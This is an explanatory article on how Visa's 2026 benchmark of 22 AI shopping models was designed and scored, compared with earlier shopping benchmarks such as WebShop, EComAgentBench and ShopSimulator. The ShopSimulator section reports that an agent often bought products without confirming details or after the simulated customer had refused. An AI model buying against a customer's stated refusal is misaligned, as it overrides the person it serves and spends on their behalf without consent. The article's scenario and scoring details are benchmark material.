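# How Visa's November 2026 test of 22 AI shopping models was designed and scored

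## What Visa tested and published in November 2026

The Visa Agentic Commerce Benchmark tests how well AI models shop for a customer. Visa published it on 5 November 2026 with a first set of results. For that first round, Visa (2026) gave 15 shopping scenarios to 22 models from 12 AI labs. Each model tried each scenario three times, for a total of 990 runs, and the models failed 42.8% of them.

A model here is the AI system being tested, such as a version of Google's Gemini, Meta's Muse, Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. It becomes a shopping agent when someone sets it up to talk with a customer, look through products and decide whether to buy one. Visa mostly calls the 22 systems "models", while the press mostly calls them "agents". A scenario is one shopping task, such as choosing a television or a laptop, with its own customer and list of needs. A run is one attempt by one model at one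 scenario.

Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that another AI agent played the customer. It stated some of its needs and withheld the rest, so the shopping agent had to ask about them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many systems to compare their scores. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) says that shopping benchmarks generally keep the tasks the same and change the agent, and proposes keeping the agent's task the same and changing the merchant's website instead. Visa used the usual design and gave every model the same 15 scenarios, so no model could score well merely by getting easier tasks.

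The industry calls the wider business "agentic commerce", which VentureBeat, a technology news site, defines as consumers delegating shopping to AI agents that can search for products, compare prices and complete purchases on their own. In research with the analytics firm Artemis, Visa also includes agents that reorder a company's inventory or buy computing power for it. In *Your AI Just Bought You a Couch. Are You Okay with That?*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2026), expects businesses to adopt agents faster than consumers do, at least at first, because the two sides of a business purchase already know each other and work under existing rules. The scenarios that Visa describes involve a customer who wants something like a new TV and has not said everything about it, and none of them include business purchases.

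### A purchase without a payment

Visa tested only the part of an AI agent's purchase that comes before the order, in which the agent finds out what the customer wants and either settles on a product or concludes that nothing on offer will do. Visa says in the release that it will later extend the testing to "checkout, payment, and order placement."

A "purchase" in the November results is the model's decision, at the end of a run, to buy a particular product or to buy nothing. No money was spent. Buying nothing could be the right choice if no product met the customer's requirements. To pass, a model had to draw out those requirements in conversation first and then make the correct choice.

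The models had to commit to a choice as a buyer would, but no money was spent, so press accounts could accurately describe the test as one of either buying or advice. Roberts wrote that Visa told 22 agents "to purchase three everyday items". Two weeks later Leme (2026), in *Agentes de IA naufragam em teste de compras autônomas promovido pela Visa*, described the same attempts to readers of the Brazilian magazine Veja as understanding what the customer wanted and indicating suitable products. Visa itself uses both descriptions. Under the heading "Buyer beware", it first counts failed runs that ended with the AI "making a purchase" and then, in the next sentence, describes some of them as runs in which the AI "recommended a purchase".

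Each wording can mislead a little. "Purchase" suggests a charge to a card. "Indicating products" suggests a list of options for the customer to choose from, and it leaves out the possibility of declining to buy. Roberts also wrote that the two best agents "made a successful purchase" 82% of the time, but 82% is the share of runs they passed, and Visa's rules allowed a model to pass by correctly declining to buy.

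Visa uses "discovery" in two senses. Rubail Birwadker, Visa's global head of growth, told Roberts that the experiment focused on "product discovery", which he called just one element of this new kind of commerce. In retail that phrase means finding products. In Visa's criteria for passing a run, "discovery" has the narrower meaning of drawing out the customer's requirements through conversation. A model could search a catalogue flawlessly but fail to learn those requirements, and so find a television the customer doesn't want.

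Visa tested the purchase decision separately from the payment because it was the stage of shopping that people were already most willing to hand over. Consumers and companies were already separating the two in 2026. In PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, Ryan McInerney, Visa's chief executive, says that people use AI to shop but do not yet let agents control payments. Forestell wrote in September that the vast majority of deployments still kept a human involved. In March, one large AI assistant scaled back the checkout inside its chat window and sent buyers to the merchant's own checkout instead, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove*.

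Payment systems also record least about this stage. Companies have built protocols that let a person authorize an agent to spend money and that produce a signed record of the transaction. *Get In, Decide, Prove* points out that these protocols do not cover the decision that led to the transaction. If an agent with valid permission buys the wrong laptop, the payment can still go through. Visa's benchmark concerns this kind of mistake. Who should pay for an agent's rogue purchase is a separate question, which Roberts describes as legally unsettled.

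### Why a card company tests shopping models

In a question-and-answer list at the end of the release, Visa says the benchmark is meant to make agentic commerce more reliable and to give the industry a consistent way to see where AI shopping works and where it needs to improve. Visa had also shared the test with leading model providers for feedback. The company says in the list that it is not declaring AI agents unready for commerce, and points to the highest-scoring models, which passed 82.2% of their attempts.

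Visa has a commercial stake in the answer, since it earns money when people pay over its network. Visa (2025) announced in December that it and its partners had completed hundreds of transactions started by AI agents, and predicted that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and checked out alone. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa would provide the payment authorization and fraud monitoring for purchases made through ChatGPT. By September, Forestell counted more than 100 companies as partners in Visa Intelligent Commerce, the company's range of products and partnerships for AI shopping, and more than 150 card issuers that were trying out payments by agents. Visa also pitches agent purchasing to merchants, citing a finding that over a third of consumers would be more likely to shop with a retailer that offers it. Visa takes this as a sign that early investment in the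 infrastructure will probably pay off.

Visa describes the benchmark as research to benefit the wider industry and "not directly" part of Visa Intelligent Commerce. The separation is not very strict, because in the body of the same release Visa discusses the models' errors and inconsistency, then the public's low trust in AI shopping, and then names Visa Intelligent Commerce as its way of tackling the problem.

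The results are more surprising given what Visa had been saying about AI shopping two months earlier. In his September essay, Forestell wrote that the obstacle was "not a question of AI model capabilities". He thought AI could already find products "quite well" and that the hard part was making the whole process secure, permissioned and reliable. Eight weeks later, Visa published a test in which models failed more than two runs in five before any question of payment arose.

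The two positions are easier to reconcile when one compares the requests involved. According to Fortune, Forestell gave the example at the June event of a customer who asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150. That customer has named the product, one feature and the price limit, so the chatbot only has to find a match. The television customer in Visa's release mentions a brand that a relative recommended and a membership with a supplier, but gives no budget, so the model has to ask for it. An AI system can be quite good at the headphones request and still do badly with the television one. Even so, Forestell's sentence about capabilities was too sweeping, at least for customers like the television buyer.

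### The trust survey

The figures on trust come from the Visa Trust Index, a survey Visa published on 9 September 2026. The Harris Poll, a polling firm, questioned 2,065 US consumers for it between 26 and 28 May. Visa (2026) reports that 72% of them had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them.

Visa repeated both numbers in the benchmark release to show how far trust lags behind use. The gap is large, but the numbers don't measure quite what the benchmark tested. The 72% covers any use of an AI assistant, not just shopping, and the 23% is about payments, which the benchmark leaves out. Neither number is the share of people who would trust an AI model to find out what they need and choose a television for them, which was the task given to the 22 models.

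Visa's September announcement, but not its November one, also reports that 61% of respondents would trust Visa to handle transactions by agents, a higher share than for any other brand in the survey. Among frequent users of AI, the share was 71%. Forestell presents this as a jump in trust from 23% to 61% when Visa secures the transaction. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the 23% measures trust in a type of software and the 61% measures trust in a well-known company. The pollsters also put the question about each brand to only about half of the sample. The survey is decent evidence that Americans were wary of letting AI pay for things in May 2026, but weaker evidence that Visa's involvement would overcome that wariness.

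### What came out when

Visa's release and Roberts's article for Fortune both appeared on 5 November. Fortune published its article online at 7 a.m. New York time, with a chart of all 22 models that it had captured from Visa's material the previous afternoon, so it evidently had the results in advance.

The release has the overall totals, the best and worst pass rates, averages for a few groups of models, and an outline of the television scenario, but it does not match scores to individual models. Roberts reports that versions of Gemini and Muse shared first place, and he gives results for a Claude agent and an OpenAI agent. He also interviewed Birwadker and describes how the simulated shopper behaved. His article calls the winning models "Aragon 4" and the Wonder version of "Meta's Making", which must be Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder.

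Visa published replays of the models' attempts and a whitepaper about the benchmark on its website, Visa Payments Frontier. Visitors can also take the test themselves.

Visa announced the benchmark in Taiwan on 12 November. *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」* (蘇, 2026), a report in Chinese, closely follows the American release and has the same 22 models and 15 scenarios, but several results differ slightly, including the failure rate, which it gives as 43.4%. It also includes a comment from Visa's general manager for Taiwan and credits the whitepaper to Visa Research.

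Leme's Portuguese-language column in Veja followed on 19 November. It is useful here mainly because it describes the task plainly. Leme reported the failure rate as 42.8%, the original American figure, a week after Visa's Taiwanese announcement gave it as 43.4%.

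## Earlier tests of AI shopping, from stated requests to hidden needs

Researchers had been testing AI systems on shopping tasks for four years when Visa published its benchmark. In the early tests, the customer wrote down everything they wanted, and a program checked whether the agent had bought it. Later tests put part of the request in a customer profile or made the agent ask for it. Scoring changed more slowly, and in 2026 most tests still based the score on the final product. An agent that guessed well without asking anything could therefore score as highly as one that had understood the customer.

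### WebShop and ChatShop

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a mock shopping site with 1.18 million Amazon products, and had crowd workers write 12,087 requests for it. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that are suitable for rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The agent reads the request, searches the site, opens product pages, picks options such as colour and size, and presses the buy button, which ends the run.

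The score is the share of the request that the chosen product satisfies, reduced if the product is of the wrong type:

score = type match × (attributes met + options met + 1 if the price is within the limit) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so a waterproof pair in the right colour and within the price limit, but with hard soles, scores 3/4. A run succeeds only if it scores 1, but any product that fits the whole request counts. The best model of 2022 succeeded 29% of the time, and human experts succeeded 59% of the time.

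Since each request stated everything the shopper wanted, an agent hardly needed to explore. *ChatShop* (Chen, Wiseman and Dhingra, 2024) reports that typing the requests directly into WebShop's search engine returned a full-score product among the first 50 results 86.8% of the time. A small ranking model then picked a correct product from those results 78.3% of the time, well above the human experts' rate.

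They therefore cut each request down to a product type and a price limit, and gave the remaining details to a simulated shopper. GPT-3.5 played the shopper and was told to reply in fewer than five words. The agent could ask five questions before choosing.

GPT-4 averaged 80.1 points out of 100 when it had the full request and 48.8 when it had only the short one. Letting it ask questions raised the lower score to just 49.7, because the models tended to choose a product too early. GPT-4 reached 68.1 when it had to alternate between questions and searches and write out its reasoning along the way.

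Chen and colleagues also replaced the simulated shopper with human participants in some sessions, and the agents' scores barely changed. This is decent support for using AI-played customers in later tests, including Visa's. However, the human participants were also playing a role, since each described a target product and wasn't shopping for themselves.

ChatShop kept WebShop's scoring, so asking questions raised an agent's score only if the answers led it to a better product. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that every successful session gets full marks, regardless of the quality of the conversation.

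### Longer requests and customer profiles

*DeepShop* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) returned to requests that state everything the shopper wants, but made them much longer and tested agents on live websites. GPT-4o wrote variants of 50 existing requests across five product categories, then added demands over up to five rounds. A demand could be an attribute such as a brand, a filter such as a rating of at least 4.5 stars, or a sorting rule such as lowest price first. The 150 requests in the final test average 62 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 18 in WebShop.

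To succeed, an agent had to meet every attribute, filter and sorting demand in the request. SeeAct, an agent that relies on images of web pages, met the product attributes 52% of the time but completed only 10.7% of the tasks. The best agent, Browser Use, completed 32%. The "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google, which the researchers graded by hand, each completed 30%. Some failures had little to do with understanding the customer. One agent couldn't drag a price slider, and others overlooked the small menus for sorting results.

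*WebMall* (2025) added some vague requests, in tasks that spanned several shops. The agent had to interpret the wording by itself. Experts had decided in advance which product pages were correct.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) went further and left the customer's requirements out of its main experiments. It showed models eight products and told them to pick one that would suit a typical person. This revealed which products and page positions the models favoured, but most of the choices had no right answer. A test that marks purchases as right or wrong needs a customer with definite requirements.

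In *AgenticShop*, Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026) took those requirements from real shopping histories. They selected Amazon customers with at least 100 reviews and had a language model turn each customer's purchases and reviews into a description of their tastes and limits. The same model wrote a checklist covering brand, price, reviews, function, appearance, and matters such as shipping and sellers. The agent receives the description but not the checklist. Depending on the task, it also receives a request for a particular product, a request that names only a category, or, in the browsing tasks, no request. The agent then searches the open web and returns a list of products.

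AgenticShop scores a system by the average share of checklist items that its listed products satisfy, with no pass mark. The best result in any setting was 37.9%, and no system scored above 21.2% in the browsing tasks. When Claude Sonnet 4 with web search had the exact title, it found the right brand and type of product 86% of the time, but its products satisfied only 38% of the checklist items. Bad links caused part of the shortfall, since about 30% of the pages it cited across the tasks did not exist or were not product pages, and these counted against it.

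An agent in AgenticShop starts with a lot of information about the customer and cannot ask for more. The test measures how well the agent applies preferences it has already been given, which is a different skill from discovery as Visa uses the term.

### EComAgentBench

*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026), published in June by employees of the online marketplace Shopee, combined hidden requirements, customer profiles and strict marking in one test. It divided each customer's requirements among three places: the opening query, which often only hints at them; a profile, which the agent must open with a tool; and a set of answers that the agent gets only by asking the right questions.

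The benchmark has 662 tasks, which remained from 921 candidates after checks removed invalid ones, such as those whose wording gave away the answer. The products come from a catalogue of 3.7 million Amazon items, and the tasks lean heavily towards electronics. Each task has about ten requirements. Across all tasks, 60% of the requirements are in the queries, 20% in the profiles and 20% in the answers to questions.

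An agent has ten tools for searching the catalogue, inspecting products, reading reviews, opening the profile and questioning the customer. It may take at most 100 tool steps and 10 clarification turns (questions to the customer), and it must finish by recommending exactly one product.

A script, rather than an AI, plays the customer. Each requirement that the agent has to ask about has a fixed reply and a list of seven to ten trigger terms. If a question contains one of the terms, the agent gets the reply. Otherwise the customer is "not sure about that" and suggests asking a more specific question. Du and colleagues chose a script so that the same question always gets the same answer, and failures are due to the agent rather than to differences in the customer's answers. The drawback is that a sensible question may not get the reply if it contains none of the trigger terms. This happened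 to 24 of 651 well-aimed questions (3.7%) in an audit.

In one published task, the customer wants a wireless charger. The query specifies reviews confirming that it charges a phone standing up or lying down, and an "older one-way trapezoidal cord connector", which means micro USB. The profile adds that the charger should be black and work with smartphones. The customer reveals two more requirements only when asked: an average rating of at least 3.5 stars and USB connectivity.

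OpenAI's gpt-5.4 asked this customer five questions. Four, including two about the connector, got no useful reply. When the model asked in the fifth whether reviews had to mention charging upright or flat, the customer revealed the rating requirement, apparently because "reviews" is one of the trigger terms. The model recommended the right charger after 32 tool calls in all.

#### Results

The seven models chose correctly in 19.5% to 57.1% of tasks, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. Its score is not comparable to the 57.2% of runs that passed in Visa's test, because that figure is an average over 22 models on different tasks.

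All seven models met a larger share of the requirements stated in the queries than of the hidden ones, which were in the customers' profiles or came out through clarification. The products gpt-5.4 chose met 88.1% of the requirements in the queries, 69.8% of those in the profiles and 70.9% of those that came out through clarification. Almost every model opened the profile, so the models missed requirements there mainly because they failed to apply preferences they already had.

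Average accuracy also fell when the query implied more requirements without stating them, from 51.8% on tasks with at most one such requirement to 27.2% on tasks with three or more.

Across all three sources, gpt-5.4 met 81.0% of the requirements but chose correctly in only 47.0% of tasks, because a product that missed even one of ten requirements counted as wrong. If each miss had been independent of the others, only about 12% of runs (0.81 to the tenth power) would have met all ten. The real figure is much higher because an unsuitable product often failed several requirements at once.

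#### What counts as correct

A run in EComAgentBench is correct if the agent names the exact target product or an alternative that another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judges to satisfy every criterion. Of the 1,838 correct runs, 1,755 (95.5%) named the exact target, so few depended on that judgment. Du and colleagues rechecked all 17 alternatives accepted from gpt-5.4 and found that each satisfied the criteria.

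Neither route requires the agent to find out what the customer wants. In the charger task, gpt-5.4 never got the customer's answer about USB connectivity, but it chose a charger with USB, so the run counted as correct.

On average, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 0.3 questions per task and gpt-5.4 asked 3.8, yet their products met nearly the same share of the requirements that customers revealed only when asked, 68.6% and 70.9%. Those percentages measure how often a product suited the customer, which can happen without the model discovering what the customer needs. Many chargers have USB whether or not the model asks about it, and the visible requirements can be specific enough to lead a model to the target product without any questions.

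### How far Visa's claim to be first holds up

Visa calls its benchmark "first-of-its-kind" in the headline. A footnote narrows the claim to the first agentic commerce benchmark in which a run passes only if the model discovers every requirement and correctly decides whether to buy. Most of the benchmark's elements were already in use. Simulated shoppers had withheld details since ChatShop, all-or-nothing success goes back to WebShop, and repeated runs were not new either.

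*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at Alibaba published in January 2026, is the earlier test whose conversations most resemble Visa's. Its simulated shopper opens with a vague wish and gives details only when the agent asks. The shopper is also told to refuse the purchase until the agent has every detail, which is almost the same as Visa's discovery requirement.

However, the agent can still buy a product after the customer refuses it. Its instructions forbid this, but they also tell it to buy the most suitable item before the conversation ends, even if the customer is still dissatisfied. The score depends on the item it buys, so a purchase the customer had refused could still count as a success. Claude Sonnet 4 did best in the conversations without customer profiles, buying a fully matching product 38% of the time. In nearly 80% of its errors at the buying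 step, it bought without confirming important details or after the customer had said no.

Two months before Visa's release, *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) graded the conversation itself. The team, mostly from the Chinese online retailer JD.com, ran the whole test five times. An AI judge scored each session from 0 to 2 on each of several skills, including clarification and keeping track of what the customer had said. GPT-5 scored 1.68 for clarification and 1.23 for keeping track. Sessions that the customer abandoned averaged only a little lower than the rest for clarification (1.25 against 1.43), but much lower for keeping track (0.23 against 0.98). An agent that asks good questions may therefore still lose the customer if it forgets the answers.

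These marks are separate from success, which in RealWorldShop means reaching a well-founded purchase decision, so a poor mark for clarification does not in itself fail a session. A session counts as an early exit if the customer leaves without committing to a purchase, so the agent gets no credit for concluding that nothing is suitable.

That option is rare in the earlier tests. An agent in EComAgentBench has to recommend something, and DeepShop checked that every request had an answer on the website. The AI-played shopper in *CustomerSim* (2026) can end a conversation without buying, but *CustomerSim* evaluates simulated shoppers, not shopping agents.

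The best precedent for a correct refusal to buy is *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, August 2026), a simulated market of buying and selling agents in which an agent can earn credit by correctly abstaining. For full credit, it must pass every required check, and the checks can cover the evidence behind a decision as well as the result. Of 861 runs that fell short of full credit, 99 ended in the same state as a run that had earned it, so checking only the final state would have missed their errors. Visa similarly says its discovery rule is there to "prevent lucky guesses". But *Agentic Commerce World* gives the agent a goal at the start, and full credit does not depend on drawing every requirement out of a customer.

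None of these tests meets both of the footnote's conditions, so the claim holds as worded. An earlier match could exist elsewhere, since new shopping tests were appearing every month or two in 2026. The claim is also narrow because Visa combined two rules that each had a near precedent, and the unqualified "first-of-its-kind" in the headline overstates the test's novelty. The release does not give the number of scenarios, out of 15, that have no suitable product, so it is hard to tell how much the no-purchase rule affected the results.

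The discovery rule makes a clearer difference. EComAgentBench marked the charger run correct, but the run would have failed under the footnote's conditions because gpt-5.4 never discovered that the customer needed USB.

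## How the purchase tasks were built

Each run in Visa's test is a conversation between a simulated shopper and the model being tested. The shopper's requirements are fixed in the scenario before the conversation starts, so the model's questions and choice can be compared against them.

### The products

Visa describes the first round as "15 shopping challenges like buying a TV, laptop, or personal care appliance". Roberts counts 15 shopping trips for each agent and names a TV, a laptop and "a hair appliance". Both descriptions would fit a set of three product types with several different customers for each, or five per type if the split were even. But the word "like" leaves room for other products, and the release does not break down the 15 challenges.

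These products suit a test about unstated needs. A customer can easily want a television without knowing which specifications matter, which is Visa's example of why shopping is difficult for AI. The needs can also be definite once stated. To give two examples that are not Visa's, a laptop may have to run a particular program, and a hair dryer for a trip from the United States to Europe has to work at 230 volts. A product page usually shows whether a laptop or dryer meets the need. A choice of sofa or dress would be much harder to mark as right or wrong, because so much depends on taste.

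### The simulated shopper

According to Roberts, the simulated shopper in the television case had a list of required attributes and volunteered only some of them.

The simulated shopper differs a little from the consumers Visa describes, who "often do not clearly know what they want at the outset". It has its requirements from the start but doesn't mention them all. A real customer who has never heard of HDR10+, a video format, can't say whether they need it, so a good salesperson would have to work it out from what they watch and how they film. A simulated shopper with HDR10+ on its list may be able to answer the question directly, which would make the task closer to interviewing a reticent customer than helping an unsure one.

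An AI plays the customer, so it can respond to questions in any wording. The scripted customer in Du and colleagues' EComAgentBench recognizes only certain trigger terms, but it always gives the same answer to the same question. An AI customer may phrase its answer differently or reveal a little more from one run to the next.

Visa must also have recorded which requirements each model discovered in conversation, because the release compares the models that uncovered the most "hidden buying factors" with those that uncovered the fewest.

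### The television scenario

The release describes one scenario in some detail. A customer asks for help choosing a new television and volunteers that a relative has recommended a brand and that the customer has a membership with a third-party supplier.

The customer's request doesn't describe what the television has to do, though its product type and brand are enough for a hasty model to start searching. The relative's recommendation also makes the brand look like a safe choice, but the release doesn't specify whether the customer insists on it, mildly prefers it or is only passing on what the relative said. Nor does the release explain how the membership matters. The membership might bring a discount, limit where the customer wants to buy, or give them longer to return the television. A careful model would ask about the brand and the membership before shopping.

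The model must then find out what the customer has held back. The release lists the budget, "format compatibility", support for HDR10+ so that the family can watch its own videos, and gaming capabilities. It introduces the last three with "such as", so the customer may have other requirements.

"Format compatibility" is vague, but at the same point in the scenario, the Taiwanese version of the announcement lists support for Dolby Vision, another video format. If the two versions describe the same requirement, this customer needs a television that handles both Dolby Vision and HDR10+.

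Roberts also gives a television example, listing compatibility with a child's gaming console, a 30-day return window and Dolby Vision as the attributes. The two examples match quite closely, since both involve gaming and the Taiwanese version mentions Dolby Vision, so they may be the same scenario. But several of the 15 scenarios may involve televisions, and their customers could easily share a requirement or two. If it is the same customer, the full list has at least five items: a budget, Dolby Vision, HDR10+, suitability for the console and the return window.

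The return window is unusual because it depends on the seller. Two shops can offer the same television with different return terms, and only one offer may be acceptable, so a model that carefully compares screens and prices could still choose the wrong one. The membership might matter here, since some retailers give paying members more time to return electronics.

The console requirement also calls for a follow-up question, because "compatible" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the television can display a game from a console, which almost any modern television can do. It could also mean that the television should show 120 frames per second, which the PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X can produce in some games but many cheaper televisions cannot display. The model has to ask which console the child has, and perhaps which games the child plays.

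### Why the video format matters

Dolby Vision and HDR10+ are competing formats for high dynamic range (HDR) video, which has brighter highlights and more detail in dark areas than ordinary video. Both address the difference in brightness between the screen a film is prepared for and the one it is watched on. A studio may prepare a film for a screen that reaches 4,000 nits, a unit of brightness, while a viewer's television reaches only 800. The television then has to compress the brightest parts of the picture to fit its range.

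HDR10, the basic format, carries one set of brightness information for the whole film. A television that relies on it may compress the brightness range the same way throughout, darkening a candlelit scene to make room for an explosion an hour later. Dolby Vision and HDR10+ add information that can change from scene to scene, so the television can adjust each scene separately.

The formats differ mainly in who backs them. Dolby Laboratories owns Dolby Vision and licenses it to manufacturers. Samsung, Panasonic and the film studio 20th Century Fox set up HDR10+ in 2017 as an alternative with no per-television royalty. Of the two formats, Samsung's 2025 televisions supported only HDR10+, while LG's and Sony's supported only Dolby Vision. Panasonic, TCL and Hisense sold televisions that supported both, but buyers had to check the individual model.

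In 2025, a customer who needed both formats would therefore have had to rule out Samsung, LG and Sony. If the relative in Visa's scenario had recommended one of those brands, the advice would have led to the wrong television. The release does not name the brand, and the products in the test may not have matched any manufacturer's real range.

Two families could make the same opening request, with the same budget and console, and need different televisions because they film their videos on different phones. Some Samsung phones can record in HDR10+, while recent iPhones record HDR video in Dolby Vision. Asking what a family films with could reveal which format they need, even if the customer doesn't know the name of either.

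In Visa's scenario, HDR10+ support is one of the things that the AI "must uncover", so the model cannot treat it as a minor preference, even though the wrong choice can make little practical difference. A television without HDR10+ can generally still play an HDR10+ video as ordinary HDR10, with less precise control of brightness, and a human salesperson might reasonably tell the customer not to worry about it.

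### An invented example

The release does not include a transcript, but a small invented case can show how the parts of a run fit together. Suppose the customer needs Dolby Vision, HDR10+ and 120 frames per second for games, and can spend up to $900. There are four televisions to choose from:

| Television | Price | Dolby Vision | HDR10+ | 120 frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the relative's brand) | $750 | No | Yes | Yes |
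| B | $820 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | $880 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | $690 | Yes | Yes | No |

Only C meets all four requirements. Consider a model that has learned only about the budget, the games and Dolby Vision, and picks the cheapest television that fits what it knows. It would rule out A and D, then choose B because it is $60 cheaper than C.

In one version of this invented conversation, the model asks, "How important is picture quality to you?" The customer replies, "Very important. We watch a lot of films." The answer is true but doesn't help the model choose between B and C. The model buys B, which cannot make full use of the family's videos.

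In the other version, the model asks, "Will you be watching any videos of your own, for example from a phone?" The customer says, "Yes, all our family videos. They're in HDR10+, so the TV needs to support that." The model rules out B and buys C.

Both questions are polite and relevant. The second works better because it is about how the customer will use the television, which leads to a specification. Nearly every customer would respond to the first by agreeing that quality matters.

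Looking at the products can also help a model think of the right question. A model that compares B and C before asking anything more will see that they differ in price and HDR10+ support, and can ask whether the customer needs HDR10+. A model that questions the customer before searching has to anticipate the differences from general knowledge.

The other hidden requirements matter in the same way, except for the budget. A model that never learns about Dolby Vision will choose A, and one that never learns about the games will choose D. But a model that knows the other three requirements and not the price limit will still choose C, because no other television has all three features. Visa's discovery rule is meant to exclude lucky results like this, where a model chooses the right product without finding out everything the customer needed.

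### When no product fits

An ordinary request can create a scenario in which the model should buy nothing. In the invented example, lowering the customer's budget from $900 to $850 is enough. Television C is now too expensive, and each of the other three lacks one required feature. No television meets every requirement, although each requirement is easy to meet on its own.

With the $900 budget, a model could miss the price limit and still choose correctly. With $850, missing any one of the four requirements leaves a television that seems to fit. Missing the price limit leads a model to buy C, and missing one of the others leads it to buy A, B or D, as before. Only a model that has all four requirements has good reason to stop without buying.

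A model could also decline for a poor reason, such as giving up too early. Roberts reports that failures included wrong purchases and runs in which the agent never proposed a suitable product. Declining is correct only when C isn't available at an acceptable price.

Visa probably had the models choose from a fixed catalogue, although neither the release nor Roberts describes one. Buying nothing could be the correct choice, and to know when it is, the people who build a scenario have to know every product the model could have bought. That is practical with a fixed catalogue but very hard on the open web, where a new offer or a price cut could make a suitable television available overnight.

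### Missing design details

The release and the press reports omit several other details of the design:

- the number of scenarios for each type of product, and the number in which nothing fits
- the number of requirements in each scenario, and how many of them the customer volunteers
- the size of the product catalogue, whether the products were real, and what tools the models had for searching it
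- any limit on questions, search steps or time
- the instructions to the models, including whether Visa told them that the customer might withhold information or that they could decline to buy
- the AI system that played the customer, and its rules for answering questions

Some of these could change the difficulty of the test considerably. Roberts says that an agent had to bring out the missing information "in a reasonable time". He may mean a formal limit on the length of the conversation, or just that the agent shouldn't ask endless questions. EComAgentBench allowed agents at most 100 tool steps, and Du and colleagues found that the models that searched most thoroughly ran out of steps more often. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model in that test, finished only 84.6% of its tasks. The models that asked questions early almost always finished, but they did no better on the hidden requirements.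 A strict limit could therefore penalize a careful model for reasons that have little to do with understanding the customer.

The number of requirements would be informative mainly when combined with the share that the customer leaves unstated. In EComAgentBench, adding implied requirements made tasks harder, but adding requirements stated in the query did not. A television buyer who states nine of ten requirements in the opening message might be easier to serve than one who has four and mentions none.

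The simulated shopper's rules matter most when a model asks a broad question, such as "What else do you need?" If the shopper answers with everything left on its list, a model could learn all the remaining requirements by asking this near the start of a run, and would then only have to find a matching product. If the shopper reveals a requirement only when a question touches on it, the model has to think to ask about games, home videos and return policies. Both designs fit Roberts's description of a customer that volunteers some information but not all of it.

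The instructions could have a similar effect. A model has an obvious reason to keep asking questions if it is told that the customer is holding something back, but if it is told only to help someone buy a television, it may reasonably take the opening request at face value. It also may not infer that it is allowed to finish without buying one.

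## What made a run pass or fail

A run in Visa's test passed only if the model discovered every requirement that the scenario gave the customer and also made the right purchase decision. Visa sets out both conditions in the footnote to its release. As a formula:

pass = (all requirements found) AND (right decision)

A good purchase cannot make up for a missed requirement, and a thorough conversation cannot make up for a bad purchase.

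The pass rate gives no partial credit. A model that uncovers four of a customer's five requirements fails the run, just like a model that asks nothing. A model can therefore get most requirements right and still fail many of its runs, as with the strict marking in EComAgentBench.

The footnote refers to "task-defined" requirements, meaning the ones that belong to the scenario. Learning another useful fact, such as the width of the customer's TV stand, doesn't help a model pass unless that fact is one of those requirements. If the customer volunteers a requirement, it presumably counts as found immediately, although the release does not say so.

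The body of the release states the discovery condition less strictly, saying the AI must uncover "enough information to justify its decision". According to 蘇, the Taiwanese announcement similarly requires enough information to avoid guessing. "Enough" can be less than the "every" in the footnote. In the invented example of four televisions, the cheapest costs $690. If the customer could spend only $600, a model that learned the price limit would have enough information to justify buying nothing. It would still fail under the footnote, because it never learned about the video formats or the games. The footnote is probably the better guide to how Visa marked the runs, because it is more exact and Visa bases its claim to be first on it.

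### The possible outcomes

In the same invented example, the customer needs Dolby Vision, HDR10+ and 120 frames per second for games. With a limit of $900, only television C, at $880, is suitable. With a limit of $850, no television is.

| What the model does | Television example | All requirements found? | Right decision? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a suitable product after full discovery | Limit $900: learns all four requirements and buys C | Yes | Yes | Pass |
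| Buys a suitable product but misses a requirement | Limit $900: never learns the price limit, but buys C | No | Yes | Fail (a "lucky guess") |
| Buys an unsuitable product | Limit $900: never learns about HDR10+ and buys B | No | No | Fail |
| Buys nothing although something fits | Limit $900: learns all four requirements, but overlooks C and gives up | Yes | No | Fail |
| Correctly buys nothing after full discovery | Limit $850: learns all four requirements and finds no match | Yes | Yes | Pass |
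| Correctly buys nothing without full discovery | Limit $850: asks only about the price limit, then declines | No | Yes | Fail |

A run fails if the model buys an unsuitable product or declines to buy when C is available, no matter how much it has learned. For example, a model might be told that the family's videos are in HDR10+ and still buy B because it misreads the product page or loses track of the answer.

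More than half of the failed runs ended in a purchase. According to the release, such a run could fail because the product did not meet the customer's "identified requirements" or because the model had not uncovered all of the requirements. The second reason covers both runs where the model bought C by luck and runs where it bought B because it knew too little. The release does not separate these two cases, so readers cannot tell how many of the failed purchases would have suited the customer anyway.

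Roberts describes the test more loosely in Fortune, where success "amounted to buying a TV that matched the shopper's needs". By that definition, a model that bought C without learning the price limit would pass, and one that correctly bought nothing would fail. Roberts does say that an agent had to elicit the missing information to succeed, but he presents this as the way to find the right television. Visa made it a separate condition, so a model could buy the right television and still fail.

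### Lucky guesses

A model can easily buy the right product without knowing everything the customer needs. Suppose the customer's limit is $900 and a model picks at random among the televisions that fit what it has learned. If it has asked nothing, it has a one-in-four chance of buying C. Learning about Dolby Vision rules out A and raises the chance to one in three. Then learning about HDR10+ rules out B and raises the chance to one in two. Once the model also knows about the games, it will always buy C, even if it never asks about the price.

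If the rule considered only the purchase, this model would pass a quarter of its runs without asking any questions. Du and colleagues use this kind of rule in EComAgentBench.

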